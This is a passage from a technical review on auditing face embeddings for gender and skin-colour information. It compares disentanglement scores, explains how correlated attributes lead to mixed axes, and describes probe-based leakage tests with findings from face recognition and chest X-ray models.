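MCC was 1 even when the embedding kept only one of ten attributes, because MCC counts only the attributes matched to an axis. R² fell in proportion to the number of attributes lost.

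The results for DCI disentanglement are less clear. Joshi and colleagues report a perfect score when nine of ten attributes are lost, and prove that this happens with large samples if a lost attribute has no importance for any axis. But they describe one of their plots as showing a steady decline. The way of measuring importance may explain the difference. A lasso can give a lost attribute zero importance for every axis. Eastwood and Williams use a random forest and measure importance as a share of the forest's splits. These shares add up to 1 even for an attribute that the forest cannot predict, so the lost attribute still counts in the score and lowers it.

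Scores can be misleading when an embedding has more axes than attributes. When Joshi and colleagues mixed every attribute into every axis, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 axes per attribute to 0.80 with ten, although the embedding was just as mixed. When they split each attribute cleanly over its own group of axes, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two axes per attribute to 0.65 with ten, although the attributes were still cleanly separated. R² collapsed in one case where the axes were curved functions of the attributes. A face embedding with 512 axes and labels for two attributes has 256 axes per attribute, far outside the range of these tests, so the size and direction of the error are hard to predict.

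**Random numbers.** If an axis has nothing to do with an attribute, their correlation in a sample of n faces has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. MCC looks for the highest correlation among all m axes, and Joshi and colleagues show that for random axes this grows roughly like

√(2 log m / n),

where log is the natural logarithm. With 512 random coordinates and 300 faces, the formula gives √(2 × 6.24/300) ≈ 0.20, so an embedding with no information about gender or skin colour would have an MCC of about 0.20. In their simulations, which used much smaller samples, the observed values were higher than the formula predicts, such as 0.83 instead of 0.48. They consider MCC unreliable with fewer than ten samples per axis, which for 512 axes means 5,120 faces. The formula then gives 0.05. R² stayed near zero for random axes because they calculated it on samples that the regression had not seen.

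R² was the steadiest score overall, but it cannot replace the others because it has the same value for a rotated embedding as for an aligned one. MCC, the most widely used score, was among the least reliable. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on recovering the factors behind data and found that 25 used MCC, nine used R² and two used DCI. Their own tests do not cover attributes with a few separate values, such as a gender label with two categories, which limits how far the results apply to audits of faces.

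### Testing an axis while other attributes are held constant

These scores are hard to interpret when attributes are correlated, because if gender predicts skin colour in the data, a perfect gender axis does too. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing only samples that match on the other attributes. If an axis tracks gender alone, its values should be unrelated to skin colour among women and among men, even if most women in the collection have light skin.

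Their score, T-MEX (test-based measurement exclusivity), applies this idea to every combination of an axis and an attribute. The researcher first writes a table of which axes should depend on which attributes. For each cell, a statistical test checks whether the axis still depends on the attribute once all other attributes are known. T-MEX is the number of cells in which the test result differs from the table, so lower values are better. For gender and skin colour, (g, s) has a T-MEX of 0, (g + s/2, s) has 1 because its first axis also depends on skin colour, and (u, v) has 2.

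The test can also find information about one attribute that appears only in combination with another, as long as the auditor has labelled both. For example, with labels for which side the light comes from, it would show that the axis r×g depends on gender.

Yao and colleagues tested T-MEX in a simulation in which a representation was supposed to capture one variable and exclude two others related to it. T-MEX averaged 0.12 for a well-trained model, 1.18 for an insufficiently trained one and 2.00 for one whose representation they had deliberately mixed. R² would have wrongly suggested that the mixed model excluded the two variables better than the well-trained one did. The mixed model's representation explained 54% and 66% of their variance, while the well-trained model's explained 75% and 80% because the two variables were related to the one it captured.

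They also argue that MCC gives mixed axes a perfect score of 1. But under the formula that Joshi and colleagues derived, mixed axes approach 1 only as the correlation between attributes becomes nearly perfect. Both papers still agree that a high MCC is weak evidence of separation when attributes are correlated.

Each T-MEX test gives only a yes or a no, so with 10,000 faces a trace of skin colour counts as much as complete mixing. With only 100 faces, the test may miss even substantial mixing. False alarms also add up, because 512 axes and two attributes require 1,024 tests. If only two of these should show a dependence, testing the other 1,022 at the 5% level would produce about 51 false alarms even for a perfect embedding. Yao and colleagues recommend a correction for multiple tests, which reduces false alarms but also makes weak dependences harder to detect. In Joshi and colleagues' tests,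 T-MEX failed on missing attributes and surplus axes, and only partly passed on correlated attributes and random numbers.

Errors in the skin tone labels can also make an axis that tracks only skin tone appear to depend on gender. A test set in which gender and skin tone are uncorrelated largely prevents this.

### What to report for two sensitive attributes

When gender and skin colour are the only attributes, a report can show the table behind the scores, at least for the few axes most closely related to each. It should give the results for the claimed gender axis separately, because it is hard to judge one axis from an average over 512.

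DCI disentanglement and MIG are worth reporting together because they detect different failures. An embedding whose only informative axis is g + s/2 has a perfect MIG but, with a random forest, a DCI disentanglement of 0. The embedding (g, s, g) has a perfect DCI disentanglement but a MIG gap of 0 for gender. The report should give the MIG gap for each attribute, name the regressor used for DCI, and calculate disentanglement using only the two sensitive attributes, so that unrelated attributes cannot raise the score.

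A report of these scores should also include R² for skin tone and the accuracy of a gender classifier, both calculated from the whole embedding on new faces. If the embedding contains no information about skin colour, a clean gender axis isn't evidence that it can separate the two. The most direct evidence is the correlation between the gender axis and skin tone, calculated separately for women and men, with confidence intervals. This makes the same comparison as T-MEX but also gives the size of any dependence, if the relationship is roughly linear. MCC adds little because it averages the individual correlations, which are more informative than the average.

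To estimate how much of a score is due to chance or to the method, the auditor shuffles the labels among the people in the test set and recalculates everything, including the choice of axis. Each person's gender and skin tone labels should stay together, so that any correlation between them remains. A hundred shuffles show the range of scores that an embedding unrelated to the labels would get with the same number of axes and faces.

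The other baseline is to put all the axes on a common scale and then rotate the embedding randomly. The rotation does not change the R² of an ordinary linear regression, so a fall in the other scores shows that the original axes were better aligned with the attributes than arbitrary ones. If one of 512 uncorrelated axes matched gender exactly, its correlation with gender would be 1, and after a rotation the best axis would have a correlation of only about 0.15. If gender were already spread over hundreds of axes, the rotation would make little difference.

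An axis can also get a high DCI disentanglement score by chance. If gender and skin colour are two perpendicular directions in the embedding, a random rotation gives every axis a random weight on each. With the sizes of these weights as importances, about one axis in seven (72 of 512) splits its importance 90/10 or more unevenly between the two attributes, and therefore scores at least 0.53. Most of these axes barely predict either attribute. A high score for one axis is therefore convincing only if the axis also predicts gender much better than the best axis does after a random rotation.

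## When gender and skin colour are correlated in the data

Theory gives little reason to expect a model trained on unlabelled images to learn axes that match gender and skin colour. The images alone do not determine the axes, even if the two attributes are independent. If the attributes are correlated, some common training methods favour axes that mix them.

### Unlabelled images do not determine the axes

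Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method that learns only from unlabelled data can guarantee axes that match the attributes. For any set of independent attributes on continuous scales, they constructed new coordinates that have the same distribution, although each one depends on every attribute. Two models that generate the same images, one from the attributes and one from the new coordinates, therefore fit the data equally well, but an embedding whose axes match one set must mix the variables in the other.

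For Gaussian attributes, a rotation such as (u, v) is enough. Rotating other distributions usually changes their shape, so the proof converts the attributes to Gaussian ones and back:

1. Replace each attribute with its percentile in the population.
2. Replace each percentile with the value at that percentile of a standard bell curve.
3. Rotate the results so that every coordinate mixes all the attributes. The distribution stays the same because the values are independent and Gaussian.
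4. Convert the rotated values back to percentiles, and the percentiles back to the original scales.

For example, a face at the 90th percentile for feminine presentation and the 50th for darkness of skin has bell-curve values of 1.28 and 0. Rotating them as in (u, v) gives 0.91 and 0.91, so the face moves to the 82nd percentile on both new scales.

*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the result holds even with infinite data, so more photographs would not help. But the theorem is about arbitrary data and models, and real images may have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit. To see whether existing methods do so, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, covering six variants of the VAE and seven data sets. The random start and the strength of the penalty seemed to matter more than the choice of method,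 and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels. A single VAE may therefore produce a convincing row of faces by luck.

Locatello (2021), in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, reports that labels for 0.01% to 0.5% of the images were enough to train and identify disentangled models on the seven data sets. In a collection of 100,000 images, that is 10 to 500 labels.

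### Why correlation favours mixed axes

A standard VAE is built on the assumption that its axes are independent, so it generates a new face by drawing the value on each axis separately from a bell curve. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) proved in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* that when attributes are correlated, a model with this assumption can fit the data perfectly only if its axes mix those attributes.

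Suppose half the faces in a collection are women's, and 65% of the women and 35% of the men have dark skin. The correlation between g and s is then 0.3 on the two-valued scales. Light-skinned women and dark-skinned men each make up 17.5% of the faces. A model with one axis for each attribute would draw gender and skin colour independently, so each of these groups would make up 25% of the faces it generates. It would produce too many faces with the rarer combinations and too few with the common ones.

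Mixed axes can avoid this error. If g and s are bell-shaped scales with equal variance and a correlation of 0.3, then g + s and g − s are independent. After rescaling, they satisfy the VAE's assumption exactly, and a model that uses them can reproduce the data perfectly. Mixed axes fit better than separate ones when the attributes are correlated, and equally well when they are independent.

The advantage may be small. It follows from Träuble and colleagues' proof that a separated model must lose at least as much fit as the mutual information between the attributes. For two bell-shaped attributes with correlation ρ, this is

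−½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits per image,

or 0.07 bits for a correlation of 0.3 and 0.74 bits for 0.8. When the correlation is weak, other features of the training may outweigh such a slight pressure.

The mixing can also be slight. *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* (Łazęcka and Szczurek, 2026) gives a formula for the uncorrelated axes that align best with a set of correlated attributes. If g and s have a correlation of 0.3, each axis correlates at 0.99 with its own attribute and 0.15 with the other. If g and s have a correlation of 0.8, the figures are 0.89 and 0.45. However, a good fit to the data does not guarantee these axes, because for Gaussian attributes g + s and g − s fit just as well.

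The proof does not cover face recognition networks that don't assume independent axes, but correlated attributes can still end up mixed in other kinds of model. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an embedding as a list of mostly zero values in the hope that each position has one meaning. They gave an autoencoder a single position to represent two features. The second feature appeared in 20% of cases where the first was present and 10% of cases where it was absent. Unless the penalty on non-zero values was strong enough, the position mixed in some of the second feature, because this made the reconstruction more accurate. An autoencoder with a position for each feature separated them despite the correlation. With embeddings from a language model, the researchers found less mixing in wider autoencoders, but some remained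 even with 65,536 positions.

### An experiment with controlled correlation

Träuble and colleagues measured the effect of correlation by training 4,260 models on images whose attributes they knew. They trained 2,880 of these without labels, using six kinds of VAE, six settings for each kind and five random starts for each setting, which gave 180 models for each of 16 training sets. The images came from Shapes3D (coloured objects in a room), dSprites (flat shapes) and MPI3D (a robot arm).

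In each correlated training set, one pair of attributes, such as object size and viewing angle, tended to rise together, while the others varied independently. The researchers set the strength of the correlation with σ, the spread around the trend as a share of the attributes' range. Values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 correspond to correlations of about 0.77, 0.40 and 0.16 if the scales are continuous.

The pairwise entanglement score measures how far a model mixed two attributes. The calculation links each axis to each attribute, weighting the link by how important the axis is for predicting that attribute. It then removes links with weights below a threshold, and raises the threshold until no chain of links connects the two attributes. The score is the threshold at that point, so a higher score means more mixing. The table gives average scores for the correlated pair, with the median of the other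 pairs for comparison.

| Data set | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Other pairs, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Stronger correlation led to more mixing on all three data sets, but the effect was large only on Shapes3D. Two other pairs of Shapes3D attributes, both involving the object's colour, also scored far above the rest when correlated. The experiment is good evidence that correlation causes mixing in these models, but the amount varied so much between data sets that the results are a poor guide to how much mixing to expect with faces.

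Of the 180 models trained on the most strongly correlated Shapes3D images, even the one with the highest DCI disentanglement mixed object size and viewing angle on two axes. On one axis, the two attributes changed together along the main trend in the data, so a viewer would easily notice the object growing as the viewpoint moved round.

The other axis ran across the trend, so as size increased, angle changed in the opposite direction. The whole traversal seemed to stay within the combinations found in the training data, so every picture would look like an ordinary training image. With a correlation of 0.77, the spread across the trend is only about 36% of the spread along it, so each attribute changes about a third as much as it does along the trend. In a collection of faces with the same correlation, this axis might make a face slightly more feminine and slightly lighter-skinned, which a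 viewer could mistake for a subtle gender axis or a change of lighting.

The same model could reconstruct images with combinations of size and angle that never occurred in training. An entangled model can therefore generate rare combinations, such as the bald women that Chen and colleagues reported. Such images are evidence that the model separates attributes only if changing one axis produces the new attribute without changing the others.

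Overall disentanglement scores showed no clear trend as the correlation became stronger, on either correlated or uncorrelated images. The researchers attribute this partly to averaging over many attributes, which can hide one badly mixed pair. When they scored only the two correlated attributes, DCI disentanglement revealed the mixing, but the other scores showed little or no trend.

The same problem makes a result in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* hard to interpret. The paper's method does not require independent axes, and its average DCI score fell only from 0.837 to about 0.80 when one, two or three pairs of Shapes3D attributes were correlated with σ = 0.1. This is a correlation of about 0.94 if σ has the same meaning as in Träuble and colleagues' experiment. The result for three pairs is encouraging because more of the attributes in the average were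 correlated, but a pairwise score would show more directly whether the method separated the correlated attributes.

Predictions also became less fair on average as the correlation grew stronger. Träuble and colleagues predicted one attribute of the correlated pair and treated the other as sensitive. They measured unfairness as departure from demographic parity, the condition that predictions have the same distribution in every group. Locatello and colleagues had already found unfair predictions with independent attributes, so correlation is not the only cause.

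### Labels, pairs and weaker assumptions

Träuble and colleagues tried to repair the trained models with a small number of labels. They found the two axes most affected, fitted a linear regression that predicts the two correlated attributes from them, and replaced the axis values with the predictions. On the most strongly correlated Shapes3D images, 100 labels reduced the average entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17. With 10,000 labels, it fell only to 0.15, still above the 0.08 for models trained without correlation. At σ = 0.4, 100 labels reduced the score from 0.26 to 0.10.

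This repair can fail if the mixture involves more than two axes or if an attribute has no natural order, as with colour categories. A small neural network can then replace the regression, but it helped less consistently. With 1,000 labels, it reduced the score from 0.30 to 0.16 for object colour and size, but only from 0.25 to 0.20 for object colour and angle. In CLIP, gender is spread over many coordinates, so correcting two of them would not be enough.

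Another remedy is to train on pairs of images that differ in only one attribute. The model estimates which axes changed between the two images and averages the values on the rest, which pushes each attribute onto its own axis. The pairs need no label for the attribute that changed. In 360 models trained this way, DCI disentanglement was much higher than without pairs, and often perfect, however strong the correlation. Unfairness also fell, in some cases to zero. Results were similar for another 1,020 models trained on pairs in which the researchers had deliberately changed an attribute.

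Such pairs are easy to make with synthetic objects, and consecutive video frames may provide them for a robot arm. Träuble and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to change an attribute such as a person's sex or race while holding everything else fixed. Two photographs of different people almost always differ in more than one way.

Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, avoid labels and pairs by replacing independence with the weaker assumption that every combination of values on two axes is possible, even if some are rare. This can help with the two-valued faces, where g and s each take the values −1 and 1, and all four combinations occur. On the rotated axes, u and v each take the values −1.41, 0 and 1.41, but only four of the nine combinations occur, so the assumption rules these axes out whatever the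 correlation between gender and skin colour.

In experiments with more than 20,000 models, this approach improved DCI disentanglement by up to 61% relative to standard methods. It needs enough examples of the rare combinations to show that they are possible. It would also help little with Gaussian attributes, whose distribution has no edges.

*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) defines attributes by how they act on the image instead of how often they occur together. It proves that several conditions of this kind identify the block of coordinates belonging to each attribute, even when the attributes are correlated. Gender presentation and skin colour may not meet these conditions, because both affect much of the face.

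### Why labels and forced independence are not enough

An embedding can mix correlated attributes even when every training image is labelled. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) show this in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, using two attributes with a correlation of 0.8 and a noisy measurement of each. The best linear prediction of the first attribute is 0.81 times its own measurement plus 0.14 times the other. The second measurement helps because the first is noisy and the attributes are correlated. The predictions explain 91.9% of the variance in the correlated data but only 87.6% when the attributes are uncorrelated.

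Forcing the two predictions to be independent makes them worse. The weights become 1.07 and −0.46, so each prediction subtracts almost half of the other measurement, and the variance explained falls to 69.8% on correlated data and 65.0% on uncorrelated data. Funke and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable. If one part of an embedding determines gender and another determines skin colour, the two parts must be at least as dependent as the attributes themselves. If they are made independent, at least one must lose some information about its attribute.

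To solve this, they require independence only among examples that share a value of one attribute. In the same calculation, this gives weights of 1 and 0 and explains 90.9% of the variance whether or not the attributes are correlated. For images, they take faces with the same gender label, for example, and shuffle the other parts of their embeddings among them. A second network tries to tell the shuffled embeddings from the real ones, and the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable.

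The method was tested on CelebA faces chosen so that most men were smiling and most women were not. A network trained only to predict the labels failed on 49% of the rare non-smiling men, while the new method failed on 25%. The attributes were gender and smiling, so the result does not show how well the method separates gender from skin colour. The method requires labels that divide the faces into categories.

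### Testing a gender axis on correlated faces

The same idea explains why an auditor should test a finished axis within each gender. Suppose half the people in a collection are women, and skin tone, measured in standard deviations, averages 0.3 for women and −0.3 for men. Gender and skin tone then have a correlation of 0.3, so an axis that equals gender exactly also has a correlation of 0.3 with skin tone.

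The table compares this axis with two mixed ones. In the balanced set, women and men have the same distribution of skin tones. The last column shows how far a face moves along the axis when skin tone increases by one standard deviation and gender stays the same.

| Axis | Correlation with skin tone, whole collection | Correlation with skin tone, balanced set | Shift within each gender |
|---|---|---|---|
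| g | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| g + s/4 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| g − 0.3s | 0 | −0.29 | −0.30 |

An auditor who looks for zero correlation with skin tone across the whole collection would reject the clean axis and accept g − 0.3s. Within each gender, the clean axis has the same value for everyone, so it doesn't vary with skin tone, but both mixed axes still do. Testing on the balanced set also identifies the clean axis correctly.

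A training method that aligned an axis with gender as closely as possible, while requiring it to have no correlation with skin tone, would produce the axis g − 0.3s. Łazęcka and Szczurek prove that this requirement never improves the total alignment between axes and attributes, and usually reduces it. In this example, the axis's correlation with gender falls from 1 to 0.95. If gender and skin tone had a correlation of 0.8, the axis's correlation with gender would fall to 0.60.

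We apply the five claims about a gender axis with skin tone as the second coordinate in each case. All three axes predict gender almost perfectly, and changing gender presentation in an image moves only the first coordinate. The claim that the axis carries no other attribute is true only of g, and only if "carrying" skin tone means varying with it among people of the same gender.

The other two claims are that no other single axis contains information about gender and that the remaining coordinates contain none even when combined. Both fail for all three embeddings on the whole collection. If skin tones follow a bell curve within each gender, the second coordinate alone predicts gender with 62% accuracy. Both claims hold among people with the same skin tone and in the balanced set. An accurate skin-tone axis will always predict gender in this collection, so the failure is not evidence that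 an embedding mixes the two attributes. It still matters to an operator who deletes the gender axis for privacy, because the skin-tone axis will still contain some information about gender.

Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, build the stratified comparison into their definition of disentanglement. Once gender is known, the gender axis must contain no further information about the other attributes:

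I(axis; other attributes | gender) = 0.

They also tested scores on constructed embeddings with four strongly dependent attributes. MIG, the FactorVAE score, SAP and modularity all fell short of their maximum when the axes were perfectly separated. Joshi and colleagues found the same for MIG.

They propose a score called minimality, the share of an axis's information that concerns its main attribute. For a fixed amount of mixing, they want the score to rise as the attributes become more correlated, because more of the axis's information then concerns its main attribute. Joshi and colleagues instead required a good score to stay the same. Their requirement suits an audit better because the axis g + s/4 gives dark-skinned and light-skinned women different values however common each group is, and the system may later process faces from a population with a different correlation.

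Minimality also falls if a gender axis varies with anything else, such as lighting or pose, so a low value does not show that the axis encodes skin colour. Even a correlation with skin tone among women or among men can arise indirectly, because images of people of the same gender still differ in hair, make-up and lighting. For example, if darker-skinned women in the collection more often have short hair, an axis that responds to hair length will vary with skin tone among women even if it does not respond to skin colour.

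## Looking for sensitive information in the other coordinates

An embedding can have a clean gender axis and still reveal gender through its other coordinates. None of the usual disentanglement scores tests those coordinates together. They can be tested directly by deleting the gender axis and training a probe, a small classifier, to predict gender from the remaining coordinates.

Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, used this test to audit an encoder that has one coordinate for each sensitive attribute. They trained the encoder on part of the data and then froze it. On the rest of the data, they removed one of those coordinates and trained a small neural network to predict its attribute from the others. For a face embedding with a claimed gender axis, the test has four steps:

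1. Divide the labelled people into a training group and a test group, so that nobody is in both.
2. Delete the gender axis from every embedding and train a new probe on the training group to predict gender from the remaining coordinates.
3. Measure the probe's accuracy on the test group. Compare it with the accuracy of a probe that has all the coordinates, and with that of probes trained on shuffled labels.
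4. Put the gender axis back, delete the claimed skin-colour axis, and repeat the test for skin tone within each gender.

After deleting a coordinate, the auditor has to train a new probe on the remaining ones. In the embedding (g, s, g), a probe trained on all three coordinates may put all its weight on the first. Its accuracy will then fall to chance when the auditor deletes that coordinate, even though the third still gives gender exactly.

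### Choosing the probe

A linear probe, such as logistic regression, multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. It can find a second or rotated copy of gender, but not information that appears only in a product. If the auditor deletes the first coordinate of (g, r, r×g), logistic regression learns weights of zero and predicts a 50% chance that any face is a woman's. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, can learn to multiply the two remaining coordinates and predict gender perfectly.

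The usual objection to powerful probes is that they may learn the task themselves instead of revealing what the embedding contains. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested this with probes that predict a word's part of speech from the embeddings of ELMo, a language model. For comparison, it also trained probes on random labels, giving each distinct word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, while an MLP scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The MLP's accuracy on the real labels is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, because the MLP could have memorised each word's label.

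A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on random ones. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the MLP. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on the real labels by only 0.1 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the way to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects the embedding.

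A probe in a face audit can memorise labels person by person, just as a probe on text can memorise them word by word. Testing on people who were not in the training data addresses this more directly than selectivity does, because the probe cannot have memorised their labels.

Selectivity can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on random labels. That would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but another of the paper's tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that an embedding cannot contain random labels. Face recognition embeddings violate this assumption, because an embedding that identifies a person determines every label attached to that person.

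An auditor looking for leakage should try several strong probes and report the highest accuracy, as long as the probes are tested on new people. The linear probe's result is also worth reporting because it shows how easily someone could extract the information.

### Shuffled labels and correlated attributes

Shuffling the gender labels among people shows what accuracy a probe can reach by chance. With 1,000 test people, half of them women, the accuracy of a probe that guesses at random has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so 52% would be unremarkable. If the coordinates contained no information about gender, the real labels would give a higher accuracy than all of 99 shuffles only 1% of the time. The auditor should shuffle labels between people, not photographs, so that all the pictures of one person keep the same label.

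Skin tone is a scale, so its probe predicts a number. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses a measure that suits this case:

error reduction = 1 − error with real labels / error with shuffled labels.

If a probe is wrong by 1.5 steps of the Monk scale on average, and by 2.5 steps after training on shuffled labels, the error reduction is 0.4.

When gender and skin tone are correlated, a probe can predict skin tone partly by detecting gender. Shuffling the skin-tone labels separately among women and among men keeps this correlation, so a probe that detects only gender will do no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the same control on language models. Its probes predicted whether the model's internal state at some point in a chain of reasoning would lead to a correct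 answer. Because this also depended on the state's position in the chain, the paper shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers it focused on beat this control.

Gender needs a similar comparison because many visible attributes are correlated with it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023) give hair length and beards as examples in *Model Debiasing via Gradient-based Explanation on Representation*, and note that the coordinates for these attributes can still contain information about gender after the gender coordinates are removed. A probe could then predict gender from the remaining coordinates even if each coordinate encoded exactly one attribute.

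To allow for correlations between attributes in the data, *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023), which describes the same audit as Creager and colleagues, trains another classifier to predict the sensitive attribute from the true values of all the other attributes. If the probe does no better than this classifier, those correlations can explain its success. The list of other attributes is complete for the paper's pictures of simple shapes but never for faces, so a probe that does slightly better on faces may only be using an attribute that nobody labelled.

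An auditor concerned only with privacy can skip this comparison, because leakage through a correlated attribute is still leakage.

### What success and failure prove

A probe that clearly beats shuffled labels on new people proves that the remaining coordinates contain information about gender. Its predicted probabilities also show how much they contain at a minimum. Öztürk and colleagues prove that

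I(gender; remaining coordinates) ≥ H(gender) − log loss,

where I is mutual information, H is entropy and the log loss is the average of −log₂ p, with p the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. With equal numbers of women and men, the entropy is 1 bit. A log loss of 0.6 bits on new people therefore means that the remaining coordinates hold at least 0.4 bits of information about gender.

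A probe at chance has a log loss of at least 1 bit, so the bound is zero or less, which is true of any embedding. The result shows only that this probe did not find the information with this training data. Another probe may still find it. In an early variant of Öztürk and colleagues' method for removing gender, the classifier used during training ended up with an accuracy of at most 51.8%, but a new MLP trained on the finished embeddings reached at least 62.2%.

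### Gender in a face recognition network

The most detailed evidence on how a face recognition network stores gender comes from Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*. They studied a 101-layer network trained to identify people, whose embedding has 512 units, or axes. They tested it on 22,357 images of 3,531 people. For each unit, they calculated the share of its variance that identity, gender and viewpoint (how far the head is turned) each explained on their own. They also tried to predict each property from all the units together.

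| Property | Average variance explained in one unit | Highest in any unit | Units with a significant difference | Result with all 512 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 69.1% | 76.1% | 100% | almost perfect matching |
| Gender | 0.45% | 4.1% | 71.5% | 91.1% correct |
| Viewpoint | 0.20% | 1.8% | 54.7% | error of 7.35 degrees |

No single unit comes close to being a gender axis, but a linear probe classified gender correctly for 91.1% of the images, compared with about 57% for always guessing "man". Parde and colleagues trained the probe on all but 300 people, tested it on those 300, and repeated this until they had a prediction for every image. In 1,000 runs on scrambled data, accuracy never came close to 91.1%. The finding that 71.5% of units passed the significance test for gender is less reliable, because the test treated about six photographs of each person as independent and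 may have passed some units unrelated to gender.

A short calculation shows how such weak units can add up. If gender explains 0.45% of a unit's variance, the averages for women and men are about 0.136 standard deviations apart. For a unit with a bell-shaped distribution and equal numbers of women and men, the best threshold would classify 53% of faces correctly. If the units vary independently within each gender, the distance between the groups in the whole embedding is

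D = √512 × 0.136 ≈ 3.1 standard deviations,

and a linear probe would be right for about 94% of faces. This is close to the 91.1% that Parde and colleagues observed. Deleting the best unit, which would classify 58% correctly by itself, would lower the probe's accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points. An auditor who deleted the most gender-like axis of this network would have removed almost nothing.

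The information is better organised by direction than by unit. Parde and colleagues used PCA to replace the 512 units with 512 perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the embeddings vary along them. Identity was strongest in the directions with the most variance. Gender peaked at roughly the 2nd to 10th directions and again at the 164th to 202nd, and viewpoint peaked at about the 220th to 230th. Every unit overlapped with all these directions about equally, so each unit mixed all three properties. A plot of the first two principal components would have left out most of the directions that carry gender information.

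These are ranges of directions rather than single directions, and the separation is approximate. The researchers did not test skin colour, and their results come from one network.

### Other face embeddings

Later research shows that face embeddings contain information about many attributes besides gender. Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Identity*, tried to predict 113 attributes from two face recognition embeddings and could predict up to 74 of them accurately.

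In *Metric Embedding Sub-discrimination Study*, Furlong, O'Brien and colleagues (2021) tried to recover attributes from face embeddings without training a probe. They split the embeddings into two groups with k-means, which clusters points by distance. The groups matched gender in one test and skin tone, labelled "dark" or "pale", in another, both with 99.3% accuracy. However, each test used only 100 hand-picked images, and faces with clear-cut attributes are easier to separate than a random sample. Because k-means relies on distances, the result also doesn't show whether individual axes encode these attributes.

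Even an embedding designed with separate parts can have gender in all of them. *Learning Disentangled Representations via Independent Subspaces* (2019) describes a face autoencoder whose embedding has five blocks of coordinates, including one for the mouth. An open mouth was easy to separate only in the mouth block, but faces labelled "male" formed clusters in every block, so deleting any one block would leave gender in the other four. These clusters suggest that the blocks are statistically dependent, since two blocks that both contain information about gender also contain information about each other. The paper instead takes the clusters as confirmation that the blocks are independent, because gender can affect the whole face.

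*Latent Feature Alignment* (Serna, 2025) describes an algorithm that searches for meaningful directions without attribute labels. It starts with a small group of faces whose embeddings are close together. It averages their embeddings, giving each person equal weight, and treats the average as a direction. It then adds the face furthest along that direction, recalculates the average, and repeats until no remaining face is far enough along.

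Serna applied the method to four face recognition networks and examined four of the resulting groups in detail. The groups were blonde white women, young Indian women, Indian men in turbans, and Chinese men with moustaches in black-and-white photographs. Each direction combines gender with ethnicity and something else, such as hair colour, clothing or the type of photograph. The algorithm looks for faces that are alike in as many ways as possible, so the networks may still have a separate gender direction.

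He also used a generator to draw faces from embeddings moved along these directions. The directions from the two groups of women made men look female, but those from the two groups of men did not make women look male. If a straight gender direction worked equally well for everyone, adding and subtracting it should have had opposite effects. Serna suggests that the embedding may be curved or may entangle some attributes, or that the directions may be too crude, but he does not settle on an explanation.

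### Chest X-rays that look unsorted

*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) compared plots with probes for six models based on CLIP's design. Two-dimensional PCA plots of the embeddings showed no clear pattern when the points were coloured by the patients' sex, race and age.

They then trained three kinds of probe on the image embeddings: a linear probe, a k-nearest-neighbours classifier (k-NN), which predicts from the labels of the most similar images, and an MLP with one hidden layer. Each patient's images were kept in the same split, so no test patient appeared in the training data for the probes. The table gives the mean area under the curve (AUC). For two groups, the AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

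| Attribute and probe | MedCLIP | BioViL | BioViL-T | MedImageInsight | CheXzero | CXR-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, linear | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Sex, k-NN | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Sex, MLP | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Race, linear | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Race, k-NN | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
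| Race, MLP | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
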